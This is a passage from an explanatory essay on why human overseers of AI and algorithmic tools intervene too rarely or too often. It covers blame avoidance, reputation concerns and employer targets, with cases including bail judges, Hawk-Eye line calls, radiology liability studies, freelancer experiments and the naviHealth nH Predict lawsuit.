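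The information theory therefore explains little of the change, and the liability theory fits it well. But Albright measured bail decisions rather than blame, and judges may have had other reasons to change. They may have read the law as an instruction, or as a sign that the public wanted more people released. Having to give a reason, however short, may also have discouraged a few from demanding money. The evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The prosecutor's critics complained in part that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A more direct test would compare records of complaints and election results after releases with and without a recommendation.

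A recommendation can change the decisions of people who oversee AI even when it adds no information. They may object less often when a screen shows "approve" beside a risk score than when it shows the score alone.

### Recommendations as reference points

McLaughlin and Spiess offer a model of why this might happen. In their model, a decision-maker bears the ordinary cost of each error, plus an extra cost, Δ, for an error made against the recommendation. Suppose that an AI system has cleared an invoice, so that holding it goes against the recommendation. The clerk should then hold it only if the chance of a fault exceeds

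(cost of false alarm + Δ) / (cost of false alarm + Δ + cost of miss)

With the company's costs, the required chance is about 5% when Δ is zero, the same as for Ines, and rises to 20% when Δ is 8.

Δ could come from audits, complaints or lawsuits, or from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse clerk would compare the outcome with what the recommended action would have produced, and feel anything worse as a loss. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ equals the cost of a false alarm, and the clerk's required chance rises from 5% to 9% even with no manager involved. Kentucky's judges may have been loss-averse in this way, so we cannot tell from Albright's results how much of the effect came from fear of blame.

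The extra penalty, Δ, matters most when the decision-maker is unsure. Someone certain that an invoice is faulty expects to make no error, so Δ has no effect. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong. A person facing that penalty may follow advice they know is mistaken, much as Nora would if nobody ever learned which of her interventions were justified.

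In the model, extra deference to a recommendation can lead people to make worse decisions than they would without one. That result assumes the decision-maker and the organization agree about how bad each error is. If they disagree, deference may help. Kentucky's legislature evidently thought judges were requiring money bail too often, so from its point of view the judges' deference was an improvement.

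### Tennis umpires and public correction

In 2006, top men's tennis tournaments began letting players challenge a line call and have it settled by Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and software that works out where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. A large screen showed the ball's path, so the whole stadium could learn within seconds whether the call was right. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls in 109 matches without these reviews and 589 with them. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye was already recording matches for broadcasters before players could use it.

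In this case the AI oversees the people, but the umpires still decide whether to intervene, because calling a ball out stops the point. A wrong "out" call is a false alarm, and a wrong "in" call is a miss.

Umpires' mistake rate on balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 8% (1.1 percentage points), but after the researchers controlled for differences between points, a drop that small could have been due to chance. Within 20 mm of the line, umpires called 49% of balls in, up from 42.8%. This is a 14.5% rise from the earlier rate, though Almog and colleagues report it as 12.6%, which is the difference divided by the later rate. The mistake rate rose by 34% (8.5 percentage points) on balls that landed just out and fell on balls that landed just in.

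Before reviews, umpires called out about 75% of the balls that were just out and 40% of those that were just in. Afterwards, they called out about two-thirds of the balls that were just out and 36% of those that were just in. Their threshold, c, therefore rose from roughly −0.2 to 0, meaning they had become less ready to stop play. Their sensitivity, d′, was roughly 0.9 before and 0.8 after, a difference small enough to be chance. Almog and colleagues likewise conclude that umpires had changed what they called, not how well they saw.

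Officials can correct a wrong "in" call more easily than a wrong "out" call. If a player successfully challenges an "in" call, that player wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball. The umpire then replays the point or awards it, and either decision can infuriate a player.

Almog and colleagues estimated how much being overruled mattered to umpires, using a model in which umpires choose how closely to watch and how sure to be before calling a ball out. If umpires give an uncorrected mistake a weight of 1, they give a wrong "out" call that Hawk-Eye overturns a weight of 1.37, which Almog and colleagues describe as caring 37% more about such errors. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average weight on a wrong "out" call rises by about 17% in the model. An overturned "in" call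 has a weight of 0.90, which is not clearly different from 1.

If the model is right, umpires disliked the correction itself, or the argument that followed it. The estimates suggest that umpires felt little relief when a review corrected a wrong "in" call, and that they found an overturned "out" call worse than a wrong "out" call that nobody corrected. An umpire who cared only about fair results might also have called more balls in, because a review can fully repair a wrong "in" call, but that umpire should have been relieved to have any mistake corrected.

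Embarrassment is a more likely explanation than career risk, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during the period. Television commentators already had Hawk-Eye's verdicts before 2006, so the change was that umpires were now corrected in front of the players and the crowd. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, and it was clear only in the earlier rounds, where organizers use more of the less skilled umpires.

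Immediate feedback made one error more embarrassing for the umpires than the other, and they avoided the more embarrassing one. Someone who oversees an AI system may likewise avoid needless halts if reviewers cannot undo them but can quietly correct a missed fault the next day.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

According to one well-known criticism, the weakest of the three premises is that overseers share blame with the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the public tends to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. In Elish's account, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

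Elish's recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Soon afterwards, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and he or she did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and that other software, which might have braked automatically, was switched off. A safety driver who remembers this case has good reason to brake as soon as she has any doubt.

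But operators also take the blame for stepping in. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have recovered on its own if the operators had left it alone. Operators who remember that accident have a reason not to intervene.

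Whether blame raises or lowers the overseer's threshold depends on how it changes the ratio of the penalties for misses and needless interventions, since β depends on that ratio. If the public doubled both penalties, the overseer might pay closer attention, but the best threshold for a given sensitivity would stay the same. The threshold falls when blame attaches mainly to misses, as it does for a safety driver, who loses a few seconds by braking needlessly.

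Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicized accident. By contrast, the press did not blame the technicians who operated Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. A duplicate payment or a wrongly refused benefit claim also tends to come to light slowly, if at all, so an overseer of such decisions has less to fear from missing an error than a safety driver does. However, Elish studied press coverage and accident reports, and did not measure whether blame changed how other operators behaved.

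### What mock jurors made of disagreement with AI

Experiments with mock jurors show more exactly how people divide blame between a doctor and an AI system, because researchers can change only the AI's output and keep the injury the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists sued for missing an abnormality. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, compared with half when an AI tool had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the tool had found it.

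The radiologist made the same error each time, but a verdict for the patient was about one and a half times as likely when the error contradicted the AI as when the AI had made it too. That difference closely resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's Δ. In signal detection terms, the radiologist who dismissed a correct alert had made a false alarm.

For a radiologist who doubts an alert, agreeing with it is therefore the safer choice. But if the same tool gives an all-clear and the radiologist suspects a missed bleed, reporting it may lead to an unnecessary follow-up, while a radiologist who stays silent could still lose a lawsuit half the time. Fear of liability would then make radiologists reluctant to overrule alerts but willing to overrule all-clears, and both effects would produce more positive findings. Some evidence suggests that real radiologists lean this way. Almog and colleagues cite a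 2022 study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, which found that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case is the more serious error.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clears were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told Brown University that people may think AI "gets everything perfect" and, once they learn it doesn't, become more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it.

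Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study in which the same team used the brain-bleed case to test how the radiologist's way of working affected the verdict. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that, after an AI alert, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault for missing the bleed if he or she had looked at the scan only once, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked twice. A second look therefore made it less risky for the radiologist to disagree with the AI, but it also takes time, which hospitals often buy these tools to save.

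Agreeing with AI doesn't protect doctors equally in every case. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found in an experiment with 2,000 American adults that giving standard care and following the AI's advice each reduced a doctor's perceived liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, since German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

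When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. The Americans, for example, rated accepting at 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting at 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, each group rated the two choices about equally reasonable. Even the lowest average rating was above the middle of the scale, so no group, on average, considered it unreasonable to reject standard advice.

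Every patient in these experiments was harmed, because a lawsuit requires harm. Doctors who are right to overrule the AI rarely face a jury, so verdicts show only how people treat overrides that fail. The ratings by Tacconelli and colleagues still suggest that liability is most likely to deter doctors from overriding the AI when its recommendation is conventional. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation can point to normal practice, but one who rejects a conventional recommendation has gone against both the AI and normal practice. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse, disagreed with both, because the hospital's protocol also called for the blood test.

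## When concern for reputation makes overseers intervene too often

Fear of blame can make overseers slow to overrule a system, but those who always agree with it risk their employer deciding that the system could do the job alone. This worry gives them a reason to intervene on weaker evidence. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how it can lead sensible people to override an algorithm they know is more accurate than they are.

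### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner suggests that the model suits an employee who forecasts a company's cash flow. Suppose an analyst predicts whether cash flow will rise or fall, and the two are equally likely. The analyst forms a private opinion, sees the algorithm's prediction and submits a forecast. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the forecast and eventually the result, but never the private opinion.

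Half of all analysts are skilled. Each analyst knows whether they are skilled, but the manager does not. A skilled analyst's opinion is right 90% of the time, the algorithm 75%, and an unskilled analyst's opinion 60%. Analysts care only about how likely the manager thinks they are to be skilled.

The company would like skilled analysts to submit their own opinions and unskilled ones to copy the algorithm, which would make 82.5% of forecasts right. But if only skilled analysts overrode the algorithm, the manager would take any override as proof of skill, even a wrong one. If an analyst copied the algorithm and was right, the manager would be only 47% sure that the analyst was skilled, so unskilled analysts would start overriding too in order to look skilled.

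Unskilled analysts would not override the algorithm every time, though. When an unskilled analyst disagrees with the algorithm, the analyst is right only one time in three. If the manager expected everyone to submit their own opinion, overriding would no longer be evidence of skill, and an unskilled analyst would do better to copy the algorithm and be right more often.

The model settles at an equilibrium between these extremes, where no analyst can gain by behaving differently. Skilled analysts always submit their own opinion. With these accuracies, unskilled analysts override in about 66% of the cases where they disagree with the algorithm. The manager then puts the chance that an analyst is skilled at:

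| | Forecast was right | Forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst overrode the algorithm | 69% | 27% |
| Analyst agreed with the algorithm | 55% | 14% |

An unskilled analyst who disagrees with the algorithm can expect to end up at about 41% whether they override it or follow it. Overriding is more likely to fail but earns more credit when it works. Real analysts probably don't choose at random, and Weitzner points out that essentially the same pattern would appear if unskilled analysts varied in accuracy and only the better ones overrode.

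In 1,000 forecasts, the algorithm makes 250 errors. An unskilled analyst corrects about 99 of them but also overrides about 198 correct predictions. This reduces accuracy to 65%, compared with 75% if the analyst had simply copied the algorithm. An unskilled analyst who cared only about accuracy would never override, so concern for reputation has lowered the threshold for intervening.

Skilled and unskilled analysts both override about 30% of all predictions in this example, so a manager who just counted overrides could not tell them apart. The company's average accuracy is about 77.5%, only slightly better than the algorithm alone. Average accuracy can even fall below the algorithm's. In one of Weitzner's own examples, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. Workers who have the algorithm's help are right 58.5% of the time on average, so the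 company would do better using the algorithm alone.

### What happens if the assumptions change

The model assumes that the manager always learns what happened, which is reasonable for cash flow but not for a halted robot. If an override hid the result in the analyst example, unskilled analysts would override in about 85% of disagreements instead of 66%. They make more bad overrides than skilled analysts do, so they gain more when nobody can check whether an override was right.

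That calculation assumes the manager estimates the odds fairly when the result is unknown. Suppose instead that the manager treated every unconfirmed override as a mistake, but otherwise held the beliefs in the table. An unskilled analyst who disagreed with the algorithm would then expect 27% from overriding and 41% from agreeing, and would stop overriding. Even a skilled analyst would gain only three percentage points by overriding, expecting 27% rather than 24%. The same lack of evidence can therefore make overseers intervene too often or too rarely, depending on how their manager interprets it.

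An overseer's incentives also depend on which choice hides whether they were right. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky action, whose success or failure everyone sees, or a safe one, which reveals nothing. An expert who fears being proved wrong can avoid that by recommending the safe action. The safe action for someone watching a robot is to halt it, but for Nora, the clerk whose suppliers complain within days if they aren't paid, it is to pay the invoice.

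Another assumption is that people know how skilled they are, which Weitzner says is unusual in models of this kind. If the analysts did not know, an override could not show that they were confident in their own skill. It might even count against them, because skilled analysts disagree with the algorithm in 30% of cases and unskilled ones in 45%. If everyone submitted an honest opinion, an override would lower the manager's estimate of the analyst's chance of being skilled from 50% to 40% before the result was known. Analysts would therefore have a reason to hide their disagreements. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes this slant toward what the audience already believes as a common theme of research on reputation and advice, although some models predict the opposite.

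People can also be wrong about their own skill. An overconfident analyst will override too often even if nobody is watching.

Finally, overriding is no inconvenience to the analysts in the example, whereas real overseers may have to write a report or hold up other people's work. If the analysts minded this inconvenience as much as losing 10 percentage points of the manager's confidence, unskilled analysts would override in about 46% of disagreements, and skilled ones would still override every time. Some inconvenience could therefore improve decisions in a workplace where people override to impress, but it would do harm where fear of blame already leads people to let faults through.

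### What people think of those who rely on AI

Weitzner's argument depends on people looking less able when they follow a machine, and several experiments have found that they do. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate physicians in written scenarios. Participants rated a physician who diagnosed unaided more highly than one who used a computerized aid, but not more highly than one who consulted an expert colleague.

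The penalty persists even though the technology is no longer new. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who used it. The effect was stronger among younger participants, who might have been expected to mind less.

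Colleagues and employers react in a similar way. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and they were right. These judgments also affected how participants assessed job candidates. But according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, the penalty disappeared when the evaluators often used AI themselves, and it was smaller for tasks that clearly benefit from AI. The penalty may fade as more evaluators use AI daily.

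These experiments compare people who use AI with people who don't. An overseer must work with the system and can choose only how often to disagree with it, so the kind of help the AI gives may matter more. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that potential patients trusted a physician's decision less if AI had suggested a diagnosis during the process than if it had supplied only analyses or images.

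*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory on a similar distinction. An AI system's recommendation may differ from a lawyer's because the system detected a clause that the lawyer overlooked. It may also differ from a hiring manager's because the system gives different weight to an employment gap that the manager also saw. The lawyer can accept the correction without much embarrassment, but to accept it the hiring manager has to concede that the machine has better judgment.

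In Li and colleagues' model, skilled people rely on their own judgment, and less skilled people ignore the AI to look like them. Hiding the AI's reasons can reduce this. A skilled person who sees only the recommendation has to consider that the AI may have noticed something they missed, so they follow it more often. The audience can then infer less about a person's ability from seeing them follow the AI, so less skilled people can follow it too. In the model, it can also help to hide from the audience whether the person followed the AI.

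Both ideas have drawbacks for oversight. An overseer often finds a fault by looking at the system's reasons, so if those are hidden, the extra misses could outnumber the false alarms prevented. On keeping the AI's advice private, Weitzner notes that the people who maintain an algorithm will want to see its output, and that a company learns less about its staff if it cannot compare the two forecasts.

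### Workers whose reliance was visible

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether this concern changes decisions. Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labor market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". After giving a first answer for each image, workers saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85% of the time. If the two answers differed, they could switch to the AI's answer or override it by keeping their own.

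A human resources specialist would later score the workers, and 30% would get a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been told to judge how accurately each person would do the same task with the same AI.

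Workers whose switching was visible overrode the AI in 44% of disagreements, compared with 36% for the others. They were also less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better.

Almog explains the result with a threshold. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to its answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. A worker who expects a penalty for switching subtracts that penalty from the threshold, which might lower it to 75%. The extra overrides occur when this worker is between 75% and 85% sure.

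A lower threshold may not fully explain the damage. In a simulation, Almog took the recommendations that the other workers had accepted and reversed a random 14% of them. The random reversals did almost exactly as much damage as visibility had. Workers who only lowered their threshold should have done less damage, because they would have started with the recommendations they doubted most. Perhaps the workers could not tell which recommendations deserved doubt, or worrying about the specialist made them choose less carefully.

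Their fear had some basis. Almog later rehired some of the workers and had them score one another, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They still marked people down for using AI, and three extra switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This may have been rational, since someone who reaches the same accuracy with less help may be the better worker.

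The effect can occur without a financial motive. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same kind of task to 220 people who would each have a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. These participants used the AI's answers 10% less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. Unlike Weitzner's analysts, who calculate how an override will affect their careers, they apparently accepted a lower chance of the bonus to avoid a moment's awkwardness with a stranger.

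### Judges who override badly

Outside experiments, it is much harder to tell why someone overrides an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested with the share expected if the algorithm had released the same number of people. This way, a judge did not count as less accurate merely for being more lenient than the algorithm.

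By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

Weitzner cites these results as consistent with the model but accepts that some judges may have made mistakes. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, which fits well with the example, where skilled and unskilled analysts do the same. But the same pattern would appear if judges overestimated their own skill, and the study did not vary who was watching the judges or what those observers could see.

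Angelova and colleagues also found other explanations for the poor overrides. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event. The judges may also have feared blame for a visible crime, but that differs from wanting to look cleverer than the algorithm. Weitzner's assumption that the truth always comes out also doesn't hold for these judges, because when they detain a defendant, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

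### What decides the direction

Whether reputation raises or lowers the threshold for intervening depends partly on what the audience sees. In Almog's experiment, the specialist could have learned everything relevant from final accuracy, and also showing the rate of switching made the work worse. A hospital that displays each radiologist's override rate may have the same problem. Radiologists have a reason to make needless changes if managers read a low rate as laziness, and to let errors through if managers read a high rate as stubbornness.

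When the audience learns the correct answer whether or not the overseer overrides the system, bluffing is risky, and the risk grows as the system improves. In the analyst example, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 85% cuts the share of disagreements in which unskilled analysts override it from 66% to about 46%. When the audience learns the correct answer after only one of the decisions, an overseer worried about reputation will tend to choose the other, unless the audience assumes the worst about that choice.

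The employer must also be unsure of the overseer's skill. Weitzner expects the problem to be small where decisions are frequent, because the employer soon learns who is good. A new employee, or one whose job the system might replace, has more to prove than an established expert. Reassurance may not be enough, however. Almog told some workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, and they overrode the AI as often as other workers whose switching was visible. They may have thought that a good record on other jobs would do little to offset looking unsure on this one.

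Avoiding the more embarrassing error can matter more to overseers than looking independent. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Overriding such a recommendation meant releasing someone who might commit a crime during the campaign. Kentucky's judges also deferred more when a recommendation could shield them from blame, and tennis umpires stopped play less often once a wrong "out" call could embarrass them in public.

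An overseer may feel pressure both to seem attentive and to avoid disputes. A radiologist in this position could reword a few of the AI tool's harmless findings each week but stay silent about a doubt that would mean suspending the tool. The override rate would look healthy to the hospital even though serious faults were still getting through.

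## How targets, workload and approval rules discourage intervention

Once a hospital starts tracking each radiologist's override rate, it influences when radiologists override the AI system, perhaps without meaning to. Employers exert this influence mainly by setting targets for agreement with the system, imposing daily case quotas, requiring a form or signature for each override, and disciplining staff. These pressures change how much work and personal risk intervening involves, so they affect even overseers who don't care about looking clever or avoiding embarrassment.

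### What each pressure does to the threshold

Ines is the clerk whose manager judges her by the company's own costs. She loses 2 when she holds a sound invoice and 40 when she pays a faulty one, which gives her a β of 0.95 and a hit rate of 85%.

Suppose her manager now wants staff to agree with the AI system, and charges Ines 5 for every invoice she holds, whether or not it was faulty. Holding a sound invoice then costs her 7. Holding a faulty one still saves her 40 but brings the charge of 5, so it is worth only 35. For a charge of t on every intervention, with correct decisions otherwise counting as 0, the formula becomes:

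β = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(cost of false alarm + t) / (cost of miss − t)]

When t is 5, her β is 3.8 and she catches 63% of the faults. If t reached 40, holding an invoice would not be in her interest, however strong the evidence.

A form that takes effort worth 5 has the same effect. Requiring a supervisor's signature adds the risk of refusal. If the supervisor turns down half of all requests regardless of merit, Ines does the same paperwork for half the result, so the form deters her as much as a charge of 10 would. Her β rises to 7.6, she asks to hold 49% of the faulty invoices, and the company stops only about 25%. If the supervisor instead refuses mostly unfounded requests, the refusals spare Ines some of the consequences of her false alarms, so she can ask more often.

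If Ines has to clear 200 invoices a day, each call to a supplier leaves less time for the rest, whether or not her doubt was justified. The quota also gives her less time to examine each invoice. If each one contains many small, independent clues and she can check only half of them, her d′ falls from 2 to about 1.4. An overseer who cared only about the company's costs would then be less sure which invoices were safe to pay and would hold more of them, about 277 in every 1,000 instead of 199, but the quota leaves no time for the extra holds.

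The effect of discipline depends on what is punished. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse, believed she could face discipline if she overrode the sepsis alert and was wrong. Discipline of this kind penalizes false alarms without changing the value of a hit. A penalty of 40 for unjustified holds would raise Ines's β to about 20, and she would still catch 31% of the faults. If the same penalty applied to every hold, she would never intervene.

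| Pressure | Terms of the formula it changes | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Target for agreement | Raises the cost of a false alarm and lowers the value of a hit | None on d′ |
| Throughput quota | The same, through lost time | Lowers d′ |
| Form or sign-off | The same, through effort and the risk of refusal | A refusal takes away the power to act |
| Discipline for unjustified interventions | Raises the cost of a false alarm | None on d′ |
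| Discipline for missed faults | Raises the cost of a miss, which lowers the threshold | May encourage closer attention |

### The naviHealth targets

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, reviews the care that older patients receive after leaving hospital. Many of them belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. A naviHealth tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, based on what happened to similar patients. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the tool's projection in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to STAT.

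Patients' families sued that November. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals, set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections "regardless of whether a patient requires more care."

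If that last allegation is true, the company was penalizing justified extensions along with unjustified ones, and that kind of penalty can stop intervention altogether. The target would also have left very little room for extensions. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average of a case manager's patients, 50 such patients would have 1,000 projected days between them, and the manager could add 10 days in total, down from 30 under the 3% target. One patient who needed ten more days would use up the whole allowance, and the manager could then extend another stay without missing the target only if other patients left early.

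A long stay shows up in the figures as soon as it passes the projection, whereas a stay that ends too soon may show up only if the patient appeals. The plaintiffs allege that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which they treat as the tool's error rate. But people probably appeal the least justified denials, so the reversal rate among those is a poor guide to the rest. The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage in 2023, Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals. Even if patients appealed 12% of denials, most wrongful denials would never appear in any record of errors.

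UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only the physicians issue denials, the company says, and they do so without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, but they set the final schedule by their own clinical judgment.

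If that account is right, a target could still influence care. A coordinator trying to stay close to the projection could schedule reviews earlier and refer more doubtful cases to the physicians, who would then deny more care even if they judged each case on its merits. The target would have changed the coordinator's threshold for referring cases, even though the coordinator never denies care.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, denies the paragraphs that allege the target and the discipline. It denies each paragraph as a whole, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the target's existence, its purpose or the consequences for people who missed it.

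The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may produce better evidence. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on March 9, requires the company to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its post-acute care coordinators and medical directors. The order does not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage. It cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and software together, so it is unclear which of them caused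 the increase.

As of September 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations are true or certified the case as a class action. Magistrate Judge Elkins had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek certification and set a trial-ready date of December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the judge extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts at a September 1 hearing and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so the certification and trial dates may have changed. UnitedHealth has changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

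Potter also describes a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, whose doctors allegedly used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed could not read a patient's file, whether or not anyone set a quota. The doctor's sensitivity to errors would be close to zero, so changing the threshold for intervening would barely help.

### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

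The naviHealth dispute lacks independent data on what staff did when they thought the tool was wrong, but researchers have such data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score a family from 1 to 20 on the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. The county made investigation the default for the highest scores, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases without investigating.

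For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the workers' decisions with correctly recalculated scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records.

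The approval rule did not stop workers from overriding the tool, and their overrides were better than random. But the study cannot show how much the rule discouraged overrides, because it did not include similar workers who did not need approval. Some workers may have accepted a high score they doubted because asking for approval was too much trouble. Others may have feared being the person who closed a case before a child was hurt, and that fear would have discouraged them from overriding the tool even without the rule.

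Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed the county's workers and watched them at work. Workers described pressure from the organization not to disagree with the tool too often. They also knew little about how it reached its scores, and they felt its aim didn't match theirs, because it predicted events over the following two years while they were concerned with whether the child was safe now. A worker judging immediate safety could therefore disagree with a score that was accurate as a prediction, and anyone counting overrides would record that as resistance to the tool.

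In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues examined four years of the county's decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the agency had followed the algorithm alone. A strict target for agreement with the algorithm would have discouraged the departures that narrowed the gap. The narrower gap does not prove that each departure was right, since that depends on which children were in danger. These studies describe the agency's practice up to about 2021, and its tool and rules may have changed since.

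### Why common metrics reward the reluctant overseer

To avoid crude targets for agreement, managers may reward accurate interventions instead. In the invoice example, this would make things worse because the bonus would go to Paul, the clerk who fears complaints from suppliers, rather than to Ines, who costs the company far less.

If the manager pays a bonus based on the share of holds that prove justified, even Paul can increase that share by raising his cut-off further and holding only the most blatant duplicates. The table shows the results for a batch of 1,000 invoices, 50 of them faulty, and a clerk with a d′ of 2.

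| Cut-off, x | Invoices held | Share of holds that were justified | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (Ines) | 19.9% | 21% | 618 |
| 2.13 (Paul) | 3.8% | 59% | 1,132 |
| 2.50 | 2.1% | 72% | 1,395 |
| 3.00 | 0.9% | 86% | 1,685 |

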